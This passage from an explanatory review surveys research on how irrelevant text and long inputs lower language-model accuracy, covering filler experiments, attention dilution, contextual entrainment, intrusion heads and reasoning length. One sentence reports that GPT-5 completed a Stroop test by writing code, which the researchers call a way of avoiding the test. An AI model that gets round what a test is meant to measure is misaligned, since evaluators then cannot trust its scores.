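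The essays used as filler are meaningful prose, so a model may try to connect them to the question. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with blank spaces instead. They also tried masking, which prevents the model from attending to the filler but keeps the evidence and question in their positions, thousands of tokens apart. In a further test, they put the spaces first, so that the evidence came immediately before the question.

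The table gives the loss in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

| Model | Task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces first, evidence beside question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama | MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
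| Mistral | VarSum | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral | HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The average loss across the eight rows is about 41 points with essays, 24 with spaces between the evidence and the question, and 14 with the spaces before both. Very roughly, the content of the essays accounts for 17 points and the distance between evidence and question for another 10. The remaining 14 are the best estimate of the effect of length itself. The average drop with the evidence beside the question was about a third of the drop with essays, although the abstract calls it "similar" to the others, which is fair for Llama on MMLU. Differences of a few points mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and Mistral's score on GSM8K without filler varied from 64.2% to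 70.6% between experiments.

Masking leaves the model with exactly the same readable words as the short version, yet it did more harm than visible spaces in five of the eight rows. This suggests that masking does more than remove distraction, so it may not isolate the effect of length. One possible reason is that models encode each token's position, and their training data rarely if ever contains two pieces of text 30,000 positions apart with nothing readable in between.

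Liu checked this directly by comparing masked filler with the same filler left visible. In a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower the score at all. Liu also repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, where scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the original result is reproducible. But since masking can lower scores by itself, neither the original result nor Liu's replication is good evidence about the effect of length.

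A person would skip over an unbroken run of 30,000 spaces, but it is unusual input for a model, which might respond as it would to a damaged file. The evidence that length itself does harm would be stronger if several unrelated kinds of filler caused about the same loss, but so far essays have done considerably more harm than spaces.

Results for the closed models suggest that any effect of length depends heavily on the model. Du and colleagues tested these models only with spaces inserted between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost an average of just over one point across the four tasks, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its published scores for VarSum match those for HumanEval at every length, which looks like a copying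 error that makes at least one of the two rows unreliable.

These experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Long stretches of nearly empty input seriously hurt the performance of two small models from 2024, even when the evidence was next to the question, but the same amount barely affected two stronger models from that period.

### One passage or several

Irrelevant text seems to do more harm when a question requires several pieces of evidence. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a single passage, with HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one. For 200 questions from each dataset, they kept a window of up to 256 tokens containing the answer. They then added passages from other questions until the input reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048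 tokens, excluding any passage that contained the answer.

Between 256 and 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where most of the loss occurred by 1,024 tokens. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 54.5% to 52.0% on SQuAD and from 50.5% to 26.0% on HotpotQA. The abstract describes the loss on HotpotQA as nearly twice the loss on SQuAD, but by these scores it was about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and about ten times as large for GPT-4.1 mini.

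The preserved window weakens the comparison. Du and colleagues quote a question asking what type of film both "500 Years Later" and "Manson" are. Answering it properly requires an article about each film, but a 256-token window around the words "documentary film" could easily contain one article and cut out the other. The model would then have to guess, which is fairly easy from a single short passage and harder when there are fifteen others. Some of the loss on HotpotQA may therefore come from having more candidates to guess from, rather than from greater difficulty in combining facts.

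Du and colleagues provide better evidence for the same pattern. They tested GPT-4o on two question sets from RULER, an established long-context benchmark, one based on SQuAD and the other on HotpotQA. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the SQuAD set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the HotpotQA set. These losses are much smaller than those Dhara and Sheth reported, although the inputs are up to 60 times longer. Because the filler consists of other documents, the losses reflect both length and competition from those documents.

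*Beyond Context Length* (2026) also found that as inputs grew, the performance of every model tested fell sharply on problems with widely scattered evidence but stayed relatively stable when the evidence was all in one place. This helps explain why a large context window can work well for looking up a clause in a contract but poorly for checking whether any two clauses conflict.

*Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, which sells retrieval software, found some losses on simpler tasks too. The 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, became less reliable as inputs grew. The simple tasks included finding a piece of information and reproducing a text, according to ZenML's summary. Results also depended on how closely the question resembled the hidden information, whether distractors were present and how the surrounding text was organised. The overall decline therefore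 combines the effects of all three, and reproducing a longer text is itself more work.

Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because customers have more reason to buy retrieval software if they can't put everything in the context window. Two of the three authors (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) co-founded the company. Independent confirmation is therefore important, and the academic studies above agree that longer inputs often lower accuracy, though they disagree more about why.

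### More work instead of more noise

An input can also grow because the model has more to do. In the Stroop test, a standard psychological test of attention, people see colour names printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. This is harder when the word "red" appears in blue, because reading is almost automatic. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave language models the test as images of word lists. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026.

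The model has to name the ink colour of each misleading word, so a list of 40 words requires eight times as many answers as a list of five. The longer list therefore does not contain a higher proportion of noise. Adding essays to an arithmetic problem, by contrast, increases the irrelevant text while the task stays the same.

*AI fails classic attention test*, a news release from PNAS Nexus, reports that GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds that GPT-4o scored 22% with 20 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at about 95% even on very long tests.

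Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for 40 words: 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. These may come from lists that mixed matching and mismatched colours. According to the news release, accuracy for the mismatched words in such lists fell almost to zero.

Dolan also reports that the models were nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of the letter X. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they also did well on long lists of matching words. The collapse happened when a long list also contained misleading words, so neither the length of the list nor the number of colours to name can explain it alone. Liu's retrieval results are similar, since neutral filler did no harm at lengths where look-alike statements did a great deal.

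Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the standard design for language models, lack a mechanism for keeping to a goal and suppressing an automatic response. In September 2025 they retested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample and found only slight improvement. GPT-5 could complete the test perfectly by writing and running code, but the researchers consider this a way of avoiding the test, much as a person could avoid it by blurring their vision.

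The results show a serious weakness in these models, but it may not be inherent to the transformer. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, though he would regard this as a skill specific to the task. *CogBattery* (2026) also found less interference in large models. In its text version of the Stroop test, models gave the written word instead of the colour on 37.6% of mismatched trials, compared with 4.2% for people. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap fell from about 33 percentage points to about 9. The text test avoids the difficulty of reading colours from an image, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the image test, and larger models might still fail on long lists of images.

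### Long inputs and models from 2026

A common way to test long context, called a needle-in-a-haystack test, is to hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Du and colleagues argue that such tests can overstate progress because a model may find a fact and still fail to use it. A developer who needs a model to compare documents or apply a policy should therefore look for scores on tasks that require reasoning over the text.

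*CL-bench Life* (2026), a test of this kind, requires models to reason over messy, fragmented material from everyday life. GPT-5.4 solved roughly 15% of the tasks at a low reasoning setting and about 22% at its highest, which used many more tokens. With reasoning switched off, several models did worse as the context grew, especially on the longest inputs. But *CL-bench Life* concludes that length alone does not determine how hard a task is and that the main difficulty is organising the material, so the low scores are poor evidence about the effect of length.

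The experiment with made-up words described earlier comes closer to isolating the effect of length in current models. It measured reasoning, since the models had no fact to look up in the added text, and the words hardly changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. This suggests that neutral filler of moderate length now does little harm on average to the strongest models. However, the experiment added only 10,000 tokens, about 1% of the largest context windows.

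Long inputs may also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten the average chain of thought of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and that longer prompts shortened it by 50%. A shorter chain is not necessarily worse, since the missing steps might have been redundant. To test whether accuracy suffered, the researchers ran each of 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems 50 times with and without a long input. They classed the problems as easy, medium or hard by how often the model solved them without the long input. Accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems, so a developer who tested a long-context system only on easy ones could miss most of the loss.

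## What noise does inside the model

Accuracy scores show that noise makes models fail, but not how. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can trace how an irrelevant sentence affects the computation, alter individual components and check whether this restores the correct answer. This work suggests that irrelevant tokens draw attention away from relevant ones, and that words become more likely in the output simply because they appeared in the input.

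### How attention divides its weight

An attention head gives a score to every token it can read. The position where the model is about to write supplies a list of numbers called a query, each token supplies another list called a key, and the score measures how well the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / (sum of e^(score of *j*) over all tokens *j*)

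The exponential is always positive, so even an irrelevant token gets some weight. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and each of *n* irrelevant tokens scores 0. Since e^5 is about 148 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token's weight is roughly 148 / (148 + *n*).

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Score it would need for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
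| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

Irrelevant tokens that resemble the relevant one reduce its weight far more than other irrelevant tokens do. A token that scores 4 takes as much weight as 55 that score 0. If ten of the hundred irrelevant tokens score 4, the relevant token's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.19.

This example leaves out a lot. A model has many heads (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024), and some may stay focused on the relevant token while others do not. A head's output also depends on the information it takes from each token, so thousands of tiny contributions from irrelevant tokens could largely cancel out while the relevant token's contribution still affects the output.

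Real attention heads also tend to give much of their weight to the first few tokens, which act as "attention sinks" when nothing else is strongly relevant. In one 4,096-token example, *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a conventionally fine-tuned model directed only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context. Some models also multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with input length, which counteracts the dilution.

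### Whether attention must lose its focus

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that in a standard transformer, dilution is unavoidable for any head that reads the whole input, if the input is long enough. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among *n* can have a weight above e^δ / *n*, which shrinks as the input grows. With a finite vocabulary and no adjustment for length, every head has a δ that holds for inputs of any length.

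The proof does not establish whether this happens at lengths people use. When Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread of scores averaged 5.69 across its heads and reached 14.78 in one of them. At the average spread, no token could have received more than about 7% of a head's attention. At the largest spread, the limit would not restrict attention until the input passed 2.6 million tokens. A head that divides its attention among many tokens may also be working properly, since many useful operations combine information from several tokens.

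Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as the sets grew. A model that has learned to select the right item can therefore lose that ability on inputs longer than those it trained on.

Longer reasoning does not automatically solve this. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, showed that the relevant token's lead over its competitors must grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the last column of the table above. In their analysis of a model that writes intermediate steps before answering, each new token reads the input through the same attention, so in a single attention layer it can pick up no more of the relevant signal than its own attention to that signal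 allows.

Bansal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fit this account. The models had to find a one-line bug in files of 5 to 10,000 lines of code. Accuracy fell sharply as the code grew, and written reasoning helped with short files but made little difference with the longest. The researchers also briefly trained the model on each input, changing only the parameters that produce queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's average scores on parts of two long-context benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The improvement suggests that poor matching between queries and keys was part of the problem, although training on the input could also have helped in other ways.

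In the simple example, multiplying every score by a factor that grows with the context's length can restore focus on the relevant token. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, doubling every score raises the relevant token's weight from 0.015 to 0.69. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which the factor has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the length. The tokens' internal representations become nearly indistinguishable if the factor is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large.

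No single rule seems to suit every model, because the necessary factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top as well as on the length. Hayase and Karakida (2026) derive the factor from that number in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. In the example above, if 10,000 tokens scored 0, multiplying the scores by about 1.8 would give the relevant token half the weight. With only a hundred irrelevant tokens, ten of them scoring 4, the factor would have to be about 2.3. This may help explain why look-alike statements did so much more harm than neutral filler in the retrieval tests described earlier. If a distractor scores higher than the relevant token, multiplying the scores makes the error worse.

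### Favouring words because they appeared

Niu and colleagues identified a second effect, which they call contextual entrainment: a token becomes more likely to come next because it appeared earlier in the context, even if it was chosen at random. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". When they put the word "Promotion" before the prompt, the models gave it a higher probability as the answer.

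The distracting words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the context made them 10 to 100 times more likely. Even a hundredfold increase from 0.1% reaches only 10%, so entrainment does not necessarily change the answer. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on capital cities, the distracting word's average rank among possible next words rose from 1,757th to about 38th, but the correct capital stayed first. Entrainment is presumably more likely to change the answer when the model is already unsure.

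Entrainment does not need a repeated phrase, unlike induction, a kind of copying that researchers already knew about. In induction, the model sees a phrase again and repeats whatever followed it the first time. But meaning does affect how strong entrainment is. When placed before a question about which continent Greece is in, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" promoted "Asia".

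To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each head an on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct and distracting words while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, the search turned off 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. With those heads off, the distracting word's rank rose only from 1,707th to 1,290th on facts the search had not used. Performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by only 0.2% to 3%.

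The search selected different sets of heads for other kinds of fact, with between 30 and 110 heads in each set. If these sets work independently, a developer would need a separate search for every kind of question. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines whether the sets are separate or part of a common mechanism.

### How much support the right answer loses

Entrainment explains why "computers" becomes more likely after a sentence about computers, but not why the raw score for "Berlin" should fall. Kukreja and colleagues measured these raw scores, called logits, which a model gives to possible next words before a softmax turns them into probabilities. The table shows how Berlin's logit changed when they put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is".

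| Class of context | Sentence added | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

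If the other logits stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would divide Berlin's odds by about ten. On this measure, the longer remark about computers did almost as much harm as naming the wrong capital.

But the other logits also change. The next table gives averages over many facts when either a short unrelated statement or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens comes first. "Lead" is the correct answer's logit minus its strongest competitor's logit.

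| Model | Short: answer's logit | Short: lead | Paragraph: answer's logit | Paragraph: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

After a short statement, the logit of the strongest competitor in Llama fell nearly as much as that of the correct answer, so the correct answer's lead barely changed. In Qwen, the statement helped. The change in the lead is a better indicator of the risk of a wrong answer than the change in the correct answer's logit alone. The paragraph reduced the lead in all five models.

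### Following the irrelevant sentence

Kukreja and colleagues then traced where the support was lost, beginning with the word "Germany". Some of a model's layers process each token separately and add information associated with it. Adding an irrelevant sentence left the information about Germany essentially unchanged. The same layers also added information associated with "Computers".

Some heads then copied material from the irrelevant sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information a head read from one token with that from another, but kept the head's attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the new token. When they removed the repeated phrase that normally triggers induction, 7% to 26% of the copying remained, so most of the copying in this test depended on that phrase. The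 remainder resembled entrainment.

Other heads, in the middle layers, seemed to filter well. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler and 19% to 27% to the correct answer when the context stated it. The correct answer still lost support, so at least part of the harm must have come through other components.

#### How the researchers scored the heads

To find these components, Kukreja and colleagues ran each question with and without an irrelevant passage and scored every head:

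intrusion score = average of [attention to the irrelevant passage × fall in the head's direct support for the correct answer]

A rise in a head's support for the answer counts as a fall of zero. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the passage and its support for "Berlin" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that question. A head that gives the passage 90% of its attention but supports "Berlin" as strongly as before scores zero. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

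The highest-scoring heads were nearly the same across tasks. In each of the four models compared, at least nine of the top ten heads on factual recall were also in the top ten on every other task. None of Llama's top twenty was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two sets of these sizes chosen at random would share no heads about half the time, so the result is good evidence that the sets differ, but not that the two effects are entirely separate.

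#### Why "Berlin" loses support

Kukreja and colleagues split the output of these heads into the part that came from the irrelevant passage and the part that came from everything else, mainly the question. The part from the passage promoted words such as "computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads' output included less from the question.

Any attention that an irrelevant passage gains must come from other parts of the text. In Llama, the selected heads' attention to a short irrelevant passage rose by 9 percentage points, 8 of which came from the start-of-text marker, an attention sink. In GPT-2 XL, it rose by 25 points, of which 11 came from the marker and 9 from the words that express the relation, such as "capital".

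The selected heads' direct support for the answer fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL but only 0.06 in Llama. This may be because the attention sink gives some models spare attention, so irrelevant text takes less away from the question. The difference also means that results from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, overstate the effect in newer models.

### Undoing the damage

Comparing runs shows which components change with the answer, but altering a component is a better test of whether it affects the answer. Kukreja and colleagues first replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the model with those from a run without irrelevant text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. In Qwen, it restored none of the loss caused by a long paragraph. The replacement also removed 33% to 87% of the benefit when the context contained the answer, so it was too indiscriminate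 to use as a defence.

They then tried two narrower interventions. The first replaced the model's internal state at the last position, in one late layer, with the state from a clean run. The second, called masking, stopped a small set of intrusion heads from reading the context at the last position. The softmax redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. If a head had given the context 20% of its attention, masking removes the context's contribution and multiplies the other tokens' weights by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

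Both interventions were tested on HotpotQA, on GSM-DC and GSM-IC, the arithmetic tests described earlier, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to noise each intervention recovered.

| Task | About 10 heads masked | Top 20 heads masked | Clean state swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
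| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The 97.6% is less informative than it looks because the swap took place at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, when the model had almost finished choosing the next word. Supplying the clean state at that point comes close to supplying the clean model's answer. The swap also needs a clean run for every problem, and anyone who has that run can use its answer directly. Kukreja and colleagues present the swap as a diagnostic reference, not a practical method.

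Masking doesn't require a clean run, so its average recovery of 57% is more relevant to practical use. However, the paper's appendix gives PubMedQA's recovery as 45.3%, not 63.3%, for the conditions where all three interventions had results. With that figure, the average would be about 52%. The GSM-IC result comes from only two models. Masking raised Mistral's accuracy from 38% to 51%, compared with 66% without noise, and Llama's from 47% to 59%, compared with 64% without noise.

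On HotpotQA, masking raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points when there were eight irrelevant paragraphs, but with four, the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4. All four masked models were more accurate with six irrelevant paragraphs than with four, which is hard to explain if the mask simply removes interference.

#### The cost to useful context

Masking heads can also stop a model from using evidence. To limit this, Kukreja and colleagues did not mask the heads that were best at retrieving answers from the context. Masking the full top twenty, including heads that also retrieved answers, recovered only about half as much accuracy as masking the selected ten.

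In the factual-recall tests, when the context contained only useful evidence, masking the selected heads reduced the correct answer's probability by 1% to 2% in relative terms, compared with 7% to 17% for masking retrieval heads. When the context included a long irrelevant paragraph, an edit that imitated the mask raised the correct answer's probability by about 2% in Mistral and 32% in GPT-2 XL, but lowered it by about 2% in Llama. It is unclear why masking had so little effect on Llama in these tests but raised its GSM-IC score by 12 points.

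Useful and irrelevant passages usually appear together, and the mask does not distinguish between them. When a prompt contained both, masking the whole context made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A developer who knew which passage was irrelevant could mask only that one, but could also simply delete it. On PubMedQA, an extra abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking lowered it to 57%.

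### Attention in right and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues studied attention in a more recent reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, using simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details that look mathematical. In one problem, the reader has a cat and a dog, and an added sentence gives a 46% probability that the animals have particular weights. Attention to the added text was much higher when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

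Lee and colleagues conclude that the model often relies on irrelevant information, but they show only a correlation between attention to the distractor and errors. The attention may have caused the errors, or some problems may have been more confusing, which led to both. When the model is already having difficulty with a problem, the extra attention may also serve to check whether the distractor is useful or to rule it out, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not run a more direct test, which would be to block attention to the distractor on the same problems and count how many wrong answers became right.

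A separate experiment varied the noise directly by adding up to ten hard negatives to each question. As the number grew, the model's output became steadily less certain, with probability spread more evenly over the possible next words. Each hard negative also made the input longer, so length may account for part of the added uncertainty.

### From single words to long reasoning

Most of the internal evidence comes from tests in which models with at most 13 billion parameters had to supply one missing word. The arithmetic of softmax applies to models of any size that use standard attention. How much focus a model loses depends on its attention scores, which outside researchers cannot inspect in closed models.

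Entrainment seems to weaken as models grow. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more likely a whole sentence became after appearing in the prompt. The effect was present across 26 models from seven families but gradually decreased with size. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were as susceptible to context as smaller ones, and that training them to follow instructions did not make them less susceptible. But that study covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and its measure counts any change in a model's answers, including changes that the context justifies.

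There is less evidence on intrusion heads in larger models. Kukreja and colleagues swapped in the clean state on Llama-3.1-70B, judging only the first token of each GSM-IC answer. An irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 40.8%, and the swap raised it to 65.6%. The results for that model do not include masking, so they do not show that the same kind of heads caused the harm. Even the ordinary and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared only six of the ten selected heads.

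Multi-step reasoning differs from word recall in ways that could help or hurt. The best sign that the findings extend beyond a single word is the improvement from masking on GSM-IC, where models wrote out their working, but its problems are short school exercises. A reasoning model might write thousands of tokens, which gives it many chances to find the fact it needs. Bansal and colleagues note that their limit on written reasoning no longer holds once an intermediate step gives the relevant token substantial attention. If the model then writes the fact down, later steps can read it from there instead of searching the whole input again. Later steps can also reuse a mistake the model has written down.

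## How errors carry forward in long reasoning, conversations and agents

Longer reasoning could protect a model from noise by giving it more chances to identify irrelevant passages and drop them. But each extra step could also introduce an irrelevant detail into the argument. After writing that detail down, the model may use it as a premise in later steps.

An experimenter can test these two claims by making the model reason for longer while keeping the problem and the noise fixed. If reasoning mainly removes noise, accuracy on noisy prompts should rise towards accuracy on clean prompts. If it mainly lets noise in, accuracy on noisy prompts should fall, and fall faster with more distractors.

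Both effects can occur in the same model, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that at each step, a sound argument has a chance *e* of going wrong and a faulty one has a chance *r* of recovering. If *w* is the current chance that the argument is wrong, then after one more step it becomes

*w* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*) × *e*

Repeating the step moves *w* towards *e* / (*e* + *r*), whatever its starting value. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 9%, that limit is 10%. After 20 steps, a model that starts out right has about a 9% chance of being wrong, while one that starts with an 80% chance of being wrong ends with about a 19% chance. Longer reasoning therefore hurts on questions the model would have got right immediately and helps on those it would probably have got wrong. If the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of being wrong reaches 18% after 20 steps and 63% after 100. Real steps are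 neither independent nor equally risky, so these figures are only an illustration.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Lee and colleagues grouped the questions in NoisyBench by how closely each distractor resembled its question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so input length does not explain the pattern. They conclude that using more reasoning tokens when distractors are present often lowers performance.

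Like the attention measurements, the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers is only a correlation. A distractor that resembles the question makes the problem harder, which could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. The extra reasoning might also have prevented some errors. An experiment would have to set the amount of reasoning, instead of just recording it, to show what effect it has.

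In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models. In the simplest task, they told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. Between the statement and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, which were either statements about probabilities ("Misleading Math") or pieces of Python code ("Misleading Python"). There were 2,500 questions of each kind.

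The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they requested a certain amount of reasoning, either with phrases such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens or with the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the other, they left the length to the models. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. The table shows the results on Misleading Math as reasoning grew longer.

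| Model | Amount requested | Amount left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | Stable | Slight fall at most |

Comparing five answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show whether the extra length led to the error. A model may write a longer answer because it has already made a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall appeared only in this comparison, so it is weak evidence that extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

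The fall in Claude Opus 4's accuracy is better evidence, because it also appeared when the researchers requested a particular amount of reasoning. On Misleading Python, requesting more reasoning lowered the model's accuracy from nearly perfect to about 80%. The test is still imperfect, because telling a model to "think harder" about two pieces of fruit may suggest that the question is harder than it looks, and the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

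Other models did not show this weakness on Misleading Python. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not change significantly when it was asked to reason for longer, and o3's improved, although o3 was less accurate overall. On GSM-IC, an arithmetic test with one irrelevant sentence per problem, models kept their high accuracy as they reasoned for longer. The harm appeared on trivial questions surrounded by material that looked like a serious mathematical or programming problem, so irrelevant text does not make long reasoning harmful in general.

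The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Models started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and ended up with a wrong answer. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

Sometimes the question itself misled models. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

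In another task, closer to ordinary use, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives, including hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Giving it solved examples largely corrected this. Results for the other models were mixed. The task tests judgement as much as resistance to noise, because sleep and stress are plausible evidence that turned out to be weak.

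### Where thinking helps

The best case for longer reasoning comes from a test with no added text. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models with questions about sentences that have clauses nested inside one another. A level 1 sentence has one nested clause, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed." A level 6 sentence has six, so readers have to work out which of seven nouns goes with which verb.

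Half of the 360 sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure but describe implausible ones, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that guesses from what waiters and mailmen usually do will get these wrong. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on.

| Level | Questions | Sentences | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
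|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hard (chains of cause and effect) | Plausible | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| 6 | Hard | Implausible | 15.6 | 60.8 |
| 6 | Easy (who did what) | Implausible | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| 2 | Medium (counting and linking nouns) | Implausible | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| 1 | Medium | Implausible | 95.0 | 82.5 |

Thinking roughly tripled or quadrupled accuracy on the hardest questions. The same model answered the same questions with and without thinking, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gain. But every word in these sentences matters, so they contain no noise to discard. The model has to resist its own expectations about the world, and doing that successfully does not show that it would ignore an irrelevant document.

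The last two rows show the opposite effect on questions that Claude already handled fairly well. When asked how many creatures or things a sentence mentioned, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found the right number, then abandoned it. This partly fits the calculation above, in which reasoning hurts when there are few errors to correct. However, thinking also raised Claude's score on easy questions at level 1, where it was already above 95%. Madhusudan and colleagues ran the thinking mode only once, and each medium score at level 1 comes from 120 questions, so smaller differences in the full results may be due to chance.

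### A wrong step in the working

The safety of long reasoning depends a good deal on how often a model recovers from a bad step. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, measured this directly for 13 models. They gave each model the first steps of a solution to a school arithmetic problem from GSM8K and asked it to finish. They kept the steps correct in one condition and altered them in one of five ways in the others, testing 100 problems for each.

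| Change to the partial solution | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Loss for GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result for a sum | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 7 |
| Different units | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 8 |
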